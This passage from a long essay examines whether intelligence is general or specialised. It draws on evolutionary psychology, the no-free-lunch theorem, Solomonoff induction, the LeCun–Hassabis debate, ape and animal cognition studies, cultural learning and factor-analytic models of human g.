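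Selection works only on what recurs, which creates a paradox for Chiappe and MacDonald's account. They try to avoid it by defining an adaptation as something that helped its owners with "sufficient frequency" over evolutionary time. Koenigshofer replies that anything that happens with sufficient frequency recurs.

Koenigshofer's own answer is that general intelligence is an adaptation to abstract relations. This depends on dividing every event or problem (*E*) into lasting relations (*I*) and new details (*n*), so that *E* = *I* + *n*. He borrows an example from the psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa, who offered it as a truly new problem. Lightning strikes a tree near a camp, and the fire spreads through dry undergrowth. This fire has never happened before, but it resembles other fires, has the same effects on whatever lies in its path, and can be put out with water or earth. Koenigshofer names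 three lasting relations: similarity, the tendency of some events to occur together, and cause and effect. He thinks people have specialised mechanisms for each.

The immune system suggests that the two accounts are more similar than they seem. Cosmides and Tooby use it as an example of a specialised organ, but it can defeat infections that our ancestors never met. It produces a huge variety of antibodies, then makes more of whichever ones attach to the germ. This method could have evolved through repeated exposure to different new germs, even though no single one could have shaped it. Human reasoning may have evolved in the same way, because people kept meeting new problems that had enough in common for one approach to work on many of them.

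Koenigshofer's mechanisms are specialised in name, but their "domains" include almost everything. A mechanism for cause and effect would help with hunting, medicine and debugging a program. His proposal is therefore a version of the shared-faculties answer. *Domains, Brains and Evolution* makes the related suggestion that several connected selection pressures might together produce fairly general mechanisms, and that in many evolutionary cases there may be no firm line between general and specialised features. Koenigshofer's argument explains how selection could have acted on abstract relations, but it doesn't establish that the brain has a separate mechanism for each one, since a single learning system might pick up all three.

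### Joining modules through language

A mind made of modules also has to combine their results. People can easily combine ideas about a place, a colour and a friend's intentions in a single thought. In *Distinctively human thinking*, the philosopher Carruthers calls this the main challenge for anyone who thinks the mind consists mostly of modules. He accepts that view himself, and proposes that language combines the modules' results.

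He starts with the mind of a typical mammal, such as a rat. Some of its modules produce beliefs about number, the shape of its surroundings, and cause and effect. Others produce desires, such as hunger. A simple system for practical reasoning takes the strongest desire and searches for a belief about how to satisfy it. If the rat wants *Y* and believes that doing *X* will bring about *Y*, it does *X*. This system can follow a short chain of such beliefs, but it cannot merge beliefs from different modules into a new one.

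Human ancestors then acquired a language faculty. It had to receive information from the modules that dealt with places, objects and other people so that speakers could talk about all three. A sentence could therefore combine information that had previously stayed separate. On this account, people think flexibly partly by forming sentences, including silent ones.

Carruthers cites experiments that Linda Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues published in 1999. The researchers showed adults where an object was hidden in a rectangular room with one coloured wall, then turned them round until they lost their bearings. To find the right corner, the adults had to combine the room's shape with the wall's colour ("left of the blue wall"). They normally did this easily, but when they had to repeat a stream of speech at the same time, which kept their language faculty busy, they often confused the right corner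 with the one diagonally opposite, where the long and short walls are arranged the same way. Clapping along to a rhythm did not have this effect.

Later work weakened the result. In 2008 Kristin Ratliff and Nora Newcombe found that adults could use the coloured wall while repeating speech if they had clearer instructions. Language may help people combine the two kinds of information without being essential.

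Carruthers offers a plausible way for a modular mind to think flexibly, but his model includes some broad parts. In it, even a rat has a reasoning system that works with many kinds of desire and belief. By the definitions used here, the language faculty is both a module, because it does one job, and a shared faculty, because it handles material from any domain that people can talk about.

### The iron law and the no-free-lunch theorem

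In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, Tooby (2015) stated the case for specialisation as a general principle: "a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others." He concluded that there can be no master algorithm for general intelligence, and he blamed this barrier for the slow progress of AI. He compared the mind to a group of "idiot savants", each brilliant in one area and hopeless elsewhere. Such a group becomes more capable as it gains members with different gifts.

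Expecting people to act on their beliefs and desires is very useful, but expecting the same of a falling rock is misleading. Tooby saw that a group of specialized mechanisms would also need common formats for sharing information and some way of deciding which one to rely on. He had once climbed halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, where his terror of falling conflicted with his need to keep moving. Whatever settles such conflicts would have to handle many domains.

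A mathematical result, the no-free-lunch theorem, seems to support the iron law. David Wolpert published the best-known version for machine learning in 1996. A small example shows the main idea. Three inputs, *A*, *B* and *C*, are each labeled yes or no, so there are eight possible ways to label them. A learner sees the labels of *A* and *B* and has to guess the label of *C*. The table compares a learner that always repeats the label of *B* with one that always guesses the opposite.

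| *A* | *B* | *C* | Guess the same as *B* | Guess the opposite of *B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| yes | yes | no | wrong | right |
| yes | no | yes | wrong | right |
| yes | no | no | right | wrong |
| no | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| no | yes | no | wrong | right |
| no | no | yes | wrong | right |
| no | no | no | right | wrong |

Each learner is right for four of the eight labellings, and no method can do better. Whatever labels the learner sees for *A* and *B*, two of the eight labellings fit them, and *C* is yes in one and no in the other. Any guess about *C* is therefore right for one labelling and wrong for the other. In larger examples too, all methods do equally well on unseen inputs when averaged over every possible labelling, so a method that does better than chance on some labellings must do worse than chance on others.

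The conclusion depends on treating every labelling as equally likely. Suppose instead that the inputs are three mushrooms of the same species and the labels record whether each is poisonous. The two labellings in which all three labels match are then far more likely than the other six. If each of those two has a probability of 35 per cent and each of the other six has a probability of 5 per cent, the learner who repeats the label of *B* is right 80 per cent of the time, while the learner who guesses the opposite is right 20 per cent of the time.

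The real world is much more like the mushrooms than like the full table. Similar things tend to behave alike, causes keep having the same effects, and most things change gradually. These patterns occur in cooking, astronomy and programming, so a learner that assumes them can do well in all three, though it will do badly in imaginary worlds with no such order. The theorem rules out a learner that succeeds everywhere with no assumptions, but not one that succeeds in a very wide range of real domains with a few good assumptions.

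It doesn't show that a few assumptions are enough, either, since people may also need many narrower ones about faces, snakes or grammar. The iron law is right that every useful assumption is wrong somewhere, but how much this matters depends on how often people encounter the exceptions. A learner can also find out from experience that rocks have no desires, if its broader assumptions allow it to notice.

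### A predictor for any computable pattern

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, developed a general method of prediction now known as Solomonoff induction. Its only assumption is a broad one, that some computer program, possibly with an element of chance, could generate the data. The data can come from the weather, a language or a game.

In its simplest form, the method works as follows:

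1. List every program that could run on some chosen computer.
2. Discard those whose output disagrees with the data so far.
3. Give each remaining program a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where *L* is its length in bits.
4. Predict the next symbol by a weighted vote.

Suppose the data so far are 01010101. One program prints 01 forever and is 20 bits long. Another prints 01 four times and then only ones, and is 30 bits long because it has to specify when to switch. Both fit the data, but the shorter program has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight. If these were the only two programs left, the method would put the odds at 1,024 to 1 that the next symbol is 0.

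Solomonoff also proved a limit on the method's errors when it predicts an endless sequence of zeros and ones. The error at each step is the difference between the predicted probability and the true one. If the shortest program that describes the source is *K* bits long, the expected sum of the squared errors is at most about 0.35*K*. Because this sum is finite however long the sequence runs, the errors must shrink towards zero. The method escapes the no-free-lunch theorem because it treats sequences with short descriptions as more likely than others.

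A fully general predictor can therefore be defined mathematically, but no real machine could run it. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible programs of exactly 100 bits, and a machine that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years. A faster machine would not fully solve the problem, because some programs run for a very long time without producing anything, and no general procedure can tell which of them will eventually produce another symbol. A computer with unlimited time could get closer and closer to the right weights, but we could never be sure how close it was.

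This is an extreme case of Cosmides and Tooby's problem of too many possibilities. A brain has to take shortcuts, and Solomonoff's proof doesn't show which kind. The brain might rely on a few shortcuts that work almost everywhere, such as looking first for causes that occurred shortly before the effect, or on thousands that each work for one kind of problem. Solomonoff's method also has no goals. It can predict what will happen after each action, but something else has to determine which outcome is worth having.

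### LeCun and Hassabis

Two leading AI researchers argued publicly about the same issues in December 2025. LeCun claimed in a podcast interview that general intelligence does not exist and that human generality is an illusion. He argued that people are specialised for dealing with the physical world and with each other, and that they seem general to themselves because they consider only the problems they can think of.

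Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in a post on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he described brains as extremely general and compared them to Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. He thought it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess and build airliners, and that someone could play chess as well as Magnus Carlsen.

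LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, but he still held that humans are highly specialised. He agreed that a trained person with endless pens and paper could in principle carry out any computation, but said that person would be extremely inefficient at most of them. He also gave a calculation about vision, based on the optic nerve's roughly one million fibres. If each fibre is either on or off, there are 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to sort all the possible signals into yes and no. He estimated that about 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits would be enough to describe every connection in a brain, so brains could carry out at most 2 to the power of 3.2 × 10¹⁵ of these sortings, a tiny fraction of the total.

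The arithmetic is correct, but every physical machine would fail the same test. Nearly all of those sortings have no pattern, so describing one requires listing the answer for each possible signal, and nobody has any use for them. LeCun's count treats each as equal in importance to recognising a face, much as the no-free-lunch theorem gives every labelling the same weight.

Hassabis's comparison with Turing machines has the opposite weakness, because a system that can run any program can't necessarily find the right one. An ordinary laptop can carry out any computation given enough time and memory, but it can't learn chemistry until someone writes a program that can. His examples of chess and airliners are better evidence, because they show what people have learned and invented with limited time and memory.

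In February 2026 Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, proposed a different goal for AI research, "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence". They define it as intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can take on useful tasks that humans cannot. They would judge a system by how quickly it learns new tasks, and they recommend specialising over trying to be good at everything.

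Much of the disagreement is about the word "general". LeCun uses it to mean able to handle all possible problems, which humans clearly can't do, while Hassabis means able to learn a very wide range of real ones, which they clearly can. The "adaptable" in the new name is close to Hassabis's meaning. Neither side claims that a person or a machine can be equally good at everything.

They do disagree about how much efficiency a system loses by being broad. Goldfeder and colleagues expect developers to get better results by specialising, while Hassabis puts more trust in general architectures that can learn almost anything. Researchers could test this by giving a broad system and a set of specialised ones the same computing budget, then measuring how well each performs and how quickly it learns a new task. Neither this test nor LeCun's calculation nor Hassabis's comparison can show whether people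 owe their range of abilities mainly to inherited expectations about objects, places and other people, or mainly to a broad ability to learn.

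## Comparisons between humans and other animals

Other primates seem to share many of our inherited expectations about the world. Seed and Tomasello (2010) report wide agreement that all primates perceive the same basic world of objects arranged in space. Yet only humans design structures such as bridges. Comparing species can help show what changed as humans evolved, including whether many abilities improved together.

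Scores on human tests can't show whether evolution improved a single general mechanism or only some faculties or tools. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that *g*, the general factor derived from such scores, is a feature of a population and doesn't measure how general any member of it is. If a single general mechanism improved after the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split about 6 million years ago, humans should outperform chimpanzees by a similar margin in most kinds of thinking. If only some faculties or tools improved, the lead should be large in some areas and small in others.

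### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees from African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans in Indonesia on the same 16 tasks. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from starting school. Ten tasks dealt with the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward as it moved. Six dealt with other minds, such as following someone's gaze or copying the solution to a puzzle. The table gives the average percentage of correct responses.

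| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Reading attention and intentions | 65 | 40 | 36 |

The children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, but the children scored 38 points higher on the social ones. If humans simply had more of some general ability, the children should have led by about the same amount on both. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special social skills, which children use to learn most of their other abilities from the people around them.

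The pattern is less clear than the averages suggest. About half of the social gap comes from social learning, which had only three trials. Without it, the children's lead on social tasks falls to 20 percentage points. The tie on causality depends on a single trial in which participants had to use a stick to get an out-of-reach reward. Chimpanzees succeeded 74 per cent of the time and children 23 per cent. The children averaged 80 per cent and the chimpanzees 63 per cent on the other three causality tasks, which involved using a noise or a change of shape to infer where a reward was, or judging which tools would work.

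Herrmann and colleagues accept that the distinctive human ability may be a general grasp of hidden causes, including other people's thoughts. Such an ability would also help with medicine and physics. The results are therefore evidence against a uniform rise in ability, but they don't show that the human advantage is purely social.

The comparison was also somewhat uneven. The chimpanzees were 10 years old on average, so the tie means toddlers had already caught up with much older apes. The testers were human, which may have favoured the children. Herrmann and colleagues mention that dogs, which in some sense evolved to live with people, do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones. This may mean that the social tasks partly measure how well an animal gets on with humans, although the researchers found no sign that shyness or boldness affected the social scores.

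### The search for a general factor in animals

If a general mechanism is evolutionarily old, other animals should have it too. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) describes two ways of looking for it. Some researchers give several tests to many animals of one species and check whether the same individuals do well on all of them. Others compare species to see whether some do better than others on all kinds of tests.

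Within a species, the best evidence comes from mice. In most studies a general factor accounts for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in scores, and mice that rank high on it also tend to do better on tests of attention and reasoning. The evidence from chimpanzees is mixed. In 2010 Herrmann's team reanalysed their data and found two separate factors in chimpanzees and three in children, but no general factor in either. In 2014 William Hopkins and colleagues gave 13 of the tasks to 99 other chimpanzees, analysed the scores differently, and found a general factor. Psychologists have found a general factor in hundreds of sets of human scores, so if the Herrmann team's tests failed to detect one in children, they could easily have failed to detect one in chimpanzees too.

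The evidence for a single general capacity looks stronger across species. In 2006 Robert Deaner and colleagues combined results from nine kinds of laboratory test on 24 groups of primates, from lemurs to great apes. The great apes outperformed all the others, and a single score for each group fitted most of the results. A follow-up in 2007 found that this score rose with overall brain size. Simon Reader and colleagues used records of behaviour instead of tests. They found that primate species with more reports of innovation also tended to have more reports of tool use, social learning and deception, and that one factor accounted for 65 per cent of the variation among 62 species.

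This suggests that primate evolution often improved several abilities at once, but there are exceptions. Spotted hyenas do about as well as monkeys on social problems without being especially good at other kinds. Marmosets and their close relatives outperform capuchins on social problems but do worse on physical ones. *A Modular Mind?* compared individual animals from seven primate species, and most of the variation depended on the species and the kind of task. Burkart and colleagues reply that individual scores are noisy, and that several of these species are too similar in general ability for a common factor to stand out.

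A later meta-analysis, *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues, 2020), cast doubt on the evidence from individual animals. It collected 555 correlations between pairs of abilities and found an average of only 0.185 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024) puts the average correlation among human tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two tests have in common, which is about 3 per cent for the animal average and 20 to 25 per cent for the human one.

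The low average correlation is compatible with the mouse results. If *k* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the largest factor accounts for (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of the variation. For six tests and a correlation of 0.185, that is 32 per cent, about what the mouse studies report. A third of the variation is less impressive than it sounds, because the largest factor would account for 17 per cent even if the six tests had nothing in common, and chance correlations push the figure higher in small samples.

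An average of 0.185 may also understate how closely animals' abilities are related. If half the variation in each test were due to luck, such as a distracting noise, a true correlation of 0.37 would be measured as 0.185. Animal tests are often at least this unreliable. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, found mostly weak correlations even between similar tasks. It also notes that 26 of the 45 correlations in three other studies were below 0.25, and that such studies typically involve fewer than 20 animals.

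Newer work has not settled the matter. In *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) report that pigeons have a general cognitive structure. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* found a common factor in dogs, but describes it as "presently only a statistical construct" that needs independent checks. Even a sound factor might reflect different processes in different animals. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* mentions the possibility that animals rely more on learned associations in these tests and people more on rules.

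Several critics of Burkart and colleagues doubt that correlations between mental abilities can reveal a general mechanism. Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch point out that random changes to a complex system usually make it work worse, so mutations that affect several mental abilities will tend to harm them all. A mouse with many such mutations might have worse memory and attention even if the two relied on entirely separate mechanisms. Ruben Arslan and colleagues add that the same cause could explain why people with higher test scores tend to be healthier and taller, even though height is not a mental ability. They want tests on less social species and comparisons with traits such as health.

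Training avoids this objection because it doesn't change an animal's genes. In an experiment on 29 mice, working memory exercises improved general performance, mainly by improving attention. This is better evidence of a shared faculty than any correlation, though the sample was small. Federica Amici, Josep Call and Filippo Aureli suggest that a few factors, such as working memory and inference, may explain differences between species better than one factor or many narrow modules.

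### A larger primate brain

The human brain is about three times as large as those of the other great apes, and most of the increase happened in the genus *Homo*, over some 112,000 generations. People who expect engineers to find a simple recipe for general intelligence often cite these figures. They argue that evolution had little time and changed the anatomy only modestly, so whatever it added must have been simple.

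Counts of brain cells partly support the argument. In 2009 Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues dissolved the tissue of four human brains and counted the nuclei in samples of the liquid. They found an average of 86 billion neurons, close to the roughly 93 billion they would expect in a primate brain of that size. The human brain therefore looks much like a scaled-up version of an ordinary primate brain. An elephant's brain is about three times heavier and has around 257 billion neurons, but only about 6 billion of them are in the cortex, compared with about 16 billion in people.

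The number of neurons doesn't fully explain differences in intelligence between species. Long-finned pilot whales have an estimated 37 billion neurons in the neocortex, over twice as many as humans, but they don't do mathematics. Lacking hands may hold them back, but how neurons connect probably matters too. For instance, a bundle of fibres that links the language areas at the front and side of the human brain reaches much further into the temporal lobe than it does in chimpanzees.

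In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane estimated that selection could spread a new variant through a species about once every 300 generations. At that rate, the human line could have acquired roughly 370 useful changes in 112,000 generations, and many of them would have affected teeth, legs or immunity instead of the brain. Later geneticists disputed Haldane's assumptions, and the true number may be many times larger. Even so, natural selection did not have time to build hundreds of complex new mechanisms from scratch.

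General intelligence could still be complex, because most of its machinery may be much older than *Homo*. Doubling a computer's memory is a simple change, but it is useless without the rest of the computer, which took decades to develop. A small genetic change can also have large effects on an existing system. In 2020 Michael Heide and colleagues put ARHGAP11B, a gene that only humans have among living animals, into marmoset fetuses, and their cortex grew larger and more folded.

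The limit on time also doesn't show how many parts of the mind changed. Selection could have made 100 changes to one general learning procedure, or one small change to each of 100 old tools. The limit is evidence against a large set of new, complex modules but not against the toolbox answer, which relies on old ones. It applies only to what people inherit, and a child can learn far more than genes could specify.

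### Other animals that learn well

Complex learning has evolved more than once. The ancestors of crows and humans split about 320 million years ago, and birds lack our six-layered cortex. Yet New Caledonian crows make hooked tools, and crows and parrots solve many of the problems that researchers set for apes. Their brains are small but densely packed with neurons. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues found that a blue-and-yellow macaw has slightly more neurons in the equivalent part of its brain than a rhesus macaque has in its cortex, although the macaque's brain is several times heavier. Octopuses are even more distantly related to us, and they too can learn to open containers and find their way through mazes.

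Crows and octopuses are better evidence than humans that evolution can produce flexible learning by several routes and with different anatomy. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom explained in 2012 that any creature able to ask how easily intelligence evolves must belong to a line in which it did evolve, even if that took extraordinary luck. Crows and octopuses lie outside our line, so their abilities avoid this bias. But no living animal except humans has developed science. That step may have been difficult, or it may have required an unusual combination of traits, such as good learning, free hands and a talent for copying others.

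### How much culture explains

Some fossil skulls from about 300,000 years ago held brains as large as ours. People began farming only about 12,000 years ago, and programming within living memory. Nearly all the difference between a programmer and an early member of our species must therefore come from what people have learned and passed on. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that culture also explains much of the difference between people and apes. On his account, individuals are not especially good at solving problems alone, but they copy one another well enough for useful knowledge to build up over generations. (Hanson has used this explanation against the AI forecasts of MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky.)

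Henrich gives the example of Robert Burke and William Wills, whose expedition ran out of supplies in the Australian interior in 1861. They ate large amounts of nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people also ate, but grew steadily weaker and died. Henrich thinks they skipped steps in the traditional preparation, such as rinsing the flour, that reduce an enzyme in the plant that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha didn't know about vitamins, but they were safe because they prepared nardoo the way their elders had.

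In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed chimpanzees and young children how to get a reward from a puzzle box, and included some actions that did nothing. When the box was transparent and the useless actions were easy to spot, chimpanzees tended to leave them out, but children kept copying them. Copying every step wastes effort on a simple box, but it is a good policy for preparing nardoo.

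Researchers have also studied how groups build on what their members discover. Lewis Dean and colleagues (2012) gave groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and nursery children a puzzle box with three stages, each depending on the one before. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage. No capuchin reached it. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The children taught one another, copied more than the other animals did and shared their rewards. Those who received more of this help got further.

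Chimpanzees, too, can evidently learn from others what they fail to work out for themselves. In 2024 Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues described a task that none of 66 chimpanzees solved during three months of access to it. After the researchers trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups to do it, 14 others learned. People may therefore differ from chimpanzees in how often and how accurately they learn this way.

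Researchers disagree about what people inherit that makes this possible. Herrmann and colleagues favour evolved social skills. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes, in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), argues that people learn even their methods of cultural learning, including imitation, from others. She thinks people inherit only modest differences from other animals, such as a friendlier temperament, closer attention to other people, and more powerful general learning and memory. In support of her view that imitation is learned, she and her colleagues trained volunteers to move their little finger whenever they saw an index finger move, and vice versa. Afterwards, seeing one finger move primed the muscles of the other. Experience can therefore change our tendency to mirror what we see. We would expect this if people learned the tendency, but an inherited one might change too.

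If Heyes is right, the mature mind could contain many specialised parts that did not evolve through natural selection. Burkart and colleagues similarly distinguish modules that animals inherit from skills that become automatic through practice. Chimpanzees from tool-using communities readily see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically similar chimpanzees from other communities do not. On this view, a broad capacity for learning from others produces the specialised skills, so evidence for culture doesn't support inherited modules.

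### Telling culture apart from reasoning

Culture can improve a technique without anyone reasoning better. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues asked people to adjust weights on a wheel so that it would roll down a track as fast as possible. Each participant had five attempts and saw the last two settings used by the previous person in the chain. The wheels became faster over the five people in a chain, but later participants did no better than earlier ones on questions about why some wheels were faster. However, everyone in the experiment could reason as humans do, so it can't show that apes who were good at copying would have done as well.

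In the early 1930s Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son for nine months. She learned some household habits but never learned to talk. Human surroundings are clearly not enough, but Gua may have been unable either to reason or to learn from others as humans do, and the experiment doesn't show which.

A better test would use unfamiliar physical problems with nobody to copy, and would follow children as they grew. If humans evolved stronger individual reasoning, children should come to outperform apes even with little relevant teaching. If children's advantage comes mostly from culture, its size should depend on how much they have learned from others. In 2014, Victoria Wobber and colleagues found that children and apes did about equally well on physical tasks at age two, but that children did better by age four. Cultural learning would produce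 this result, but so would reasoning that matures slowly. Comparing children of the same age from communities with very different kinds of teaching would help distinguish these explanations.

A child who beats an ape while working alone may still be relying on words and ideas that other people supplied. Chimpanzees can benefit from such help too. They usually struggle to match a pair of identical objects with another identical pair when the two pairs have no object in common. In 1997 Roger Thompson, David Oden and Sarah Boysen found that chimpanzees could do it if they had previously learned to use tokens for "same" and "different". People supplied the tokens, but the chimpanzees used what they had learned to solve new problems on their own.

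## Correlations among human test scores

In 1904 Charles Spearman, an English psychologist, compared pupils' marks in several school subjects and found that those who did well in one usually did well in the others. Marks in French and mathematics, for example, had a correlation of 0.67. A correlation of 1 would mean that one mark predicted the other perfectly, and 0 that it didn't help predict the other at all. Squaring 0.67 gives about 0.45, so the two subjects shared about 45 per cent of their variance, the standard measure of how widely scores differ.

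Researchers have since found the same pattern, which they call the positive manifold, in many sets of mental tests and many populations. Someone with a large vocabulary is likely to be better than average at completing visual patterns and remembering lists of digits, though there are many exceptions.

### How factor analysis finds *g*

Spearman invented factor analysis to find out whether a single dimension could account for such correlations. The table gives made-up results for four tests.

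| | Reasoning | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Vocabulary | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Arithmetic | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Memory | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

Suppose each score depends on a general factor, *g*, and on something peculiar to that test. A test's correlation with *g* is its loading. If nothing except *g* links the tests, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings. Three of the correlations then give the square of the loading for reasoning, 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. Dividing the other numbers in the top row by 0.8 gives loadings of 0.7 for vocabulary, 0.6 for arithmetic and 0.5 for memory.

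The correlations of memory with vocabulary and arithmetic provide a check, because the calculation has not yet used them. The loadings predict 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, which match the table exactly. Real data never fit this neatly. If one factor explained all the correlations, we could split any four tests into two pairs, multiply the two pairs' correlations, and get the same product for all three possible pairings. Spearman's figures for classics, French, English and mathematics give 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47.

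Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variance that *g* accounts for. The average for the four made-up tests is 44 per cent. Principal component analysis, a related method that many researchers use instead, would give 57 per cent for the same table because it also counts some of the variation peculiar to each test. In real sets of tests, the share is usually 40 to 60 per cent, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which applies the same method to AI systems.

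A single general factor, *g*, rarely explains all the correlations among test scores. Tests of vocabulary and reading correlate more closely with each other than *g* alone would predict, and so do tests that involve rotating shapes. In 1993 the psychologist John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 sets of data and found a hierarchy of abilities with three levels. Narrow abilities, such as spelling, are at the bottom. Broad abilities, including fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised knowledge (what a person has learned), are in the middle. The broad abilities also correlate with each other, and *g* is at the top.

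The *g* from one set of tests is almost the same as the *g* from another. In a 2004 study by Wendy Johnson and colleagues, 436 adults took three sets of tests that psychologists had designed independently. The general factors from the three sets correlated with one another at 0.99 or higher, which suggests that *g* doesn't depend much on one designer's choice of questions.

None of this shows what *g* is. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, compare thermometers with a cost-of-living index. The readings of several thermometers carried from place to place rise and fall together because temperature causes all of them. A cost-of-living index rises when many prices rise, but it doesn't cause them to. Spearman thought *g* was like temperature and suggested it might be a kind of mental energy. Others have proposed working memory,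 brain size or the speed at which the brain processes information, but van der Maas and colleagues note that a century of research has produced no agreement.

### Thomson's sampling model

Godfrey Thomson, a British educational psychologist, showed in 1916 that *g* could be like the index. He made up test scores by throwing dice, with no general cause behind them, and the scores had the pattern that Spearman had taken as evidence for a general cause.

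Thomson explained the correlations by proposing that each test draws on a sample from a large number of small mental elements, which he called bonds. Suppose there are 100 elements, and being good at one makes a person no more likely to be good at any other. Two tests each draw on their own random 50, and a person's score on a test is the sum of their strengths in its elements. On average, half of the first test's elements will also be in the second, so the tests share about 25. If all the elements vary equally from person to person, the correlation is the number shared divided by the number in each test, or 25/50 = 0.5.

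The rule also works for tests of different sizes. If there are *n* elements and two tests draw on proportions *p* and *q* of them, the tests contain *np* and *nq* elements and share about *npq*. The correlation is then

*r* = *npq* / √(*np* × *nq*) = √(*pq*)

This is the same as √*p* × √*q*, so every correlation is the product of two numbers, one for each test. A single general factor produces exactly that pattern, with √*p* and √*q* as the loadings. Four tests that drew on 64, 49, 36 and 25 per cent of the elements would have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, which give the made-up table as their expected correlations. We therefore can't tell from the table whether one cause or many produced the correlations.

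Johnson's result doesn't rule out Thomson's model either. If every test samples from the same pool, any large set of tests will cover the pool fairly evenly, and the general factors from two such sets will be almost identical.

The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected that some very narrow tests correlate strongly with *g*, although a narrow test should draw on few elements. They also pointed to pairs of tests that seem to have little in common but correlate closely, such as searching a display and searching one's memory. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards seem much more alike, but often correlate only modestly. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that these findings are robust. Even if they are, a test that looks narrow may require many processes. The objections do count against the simplest version of the model, in which tests draw their elements at random.

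### Executive processes that many tests share

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed a less random version in 2016, called process overlap theory. They think that tests draw on some processes specific to words, shapes or numbers, and on executive processes, which keep a goal in mind, hold information ready and shut out distractions. Most tests need some executive processes, and tests of fluid reasoning need the most. There are several executive processes, and none of them is *g*.

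The theory also holds that strength in one kind of process cannot make up for weakness in the other. A person who loses track of the question will get it wrong, however good they are at rotating shapes. In a simple case, each question has an executive step and a specific step, and the chance of a right answer is the product of the chances of completing each step.

| | Executive step | Verbal step | Spatial step | Verbal questions right | Spatial questions right |
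|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak executive processes | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 45% | 45% |
| Weak spatial processes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 81% | 45% |

A weak executive process lowers scores on both verbal and spatial tests, while a weak spatial process lowers only the spatial score. If people vary in their executive processes, the two scores will therefore correlate even when verbal and spatial skills are unrelated.

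Because the chances of completing each step multiply, improving one step raises the score more when the other is strong. For someone with a 0.9 chance of completing the executive step, improving the spatial step from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the score from 45 to 81 per cent. For someone with a 0.3 chance, the same improvement raises the score only from 15 to 27 per cent. Specific strengths should therefore be easier to see in people with strong executive processes, and tests should correlate less closely among high scorers. Spearman reported in 1927 that the average correlation between tests was 0.47 among ordinary children and 0.78 among children with intellectual disabilities. A 2017 meta-analysis by Diego Blum and Heinz Holling also found weaker correlations at higher levels of ability. These findings support the theory but don't prove it, because other theories can also explain the trend.

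### Abilities that help each other grow

In Thomson's model and in process overlap theory, scores correlate because tests use some of the same processes. If tests could measure each of Thomson's elements separately, the scores would not correlate. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues suggested that separate abilities could come to correlate because they help one another develop. For instance, a child who knows more words can follow more explanations, and a child who reasons well can work out what new words mean. They called this mutualism, after the term for relationships between species that benefit both.

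They took their equation from models of animal populations. It gives the rate at which an ability grows:

d*xᵢ*/d*t* = *aᵢxᵢ*(1 − *xᵢ*/*Kᵢ*) + *aᵢ* Σ *Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ*/*Kᵢ*

Here *xᵢ* is the person's current level in ability *i*, *aᵢ* sets how quickly it grows, and *Kᵢ* is the limit it would reach without help from other abilities. *Mᵢⱼ* is how much ability *j* helps ability *i*, and the sum covers all the other abilities. The first part of the equation describes growth that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off at the limit, and the second part adds the help from the other abilities.

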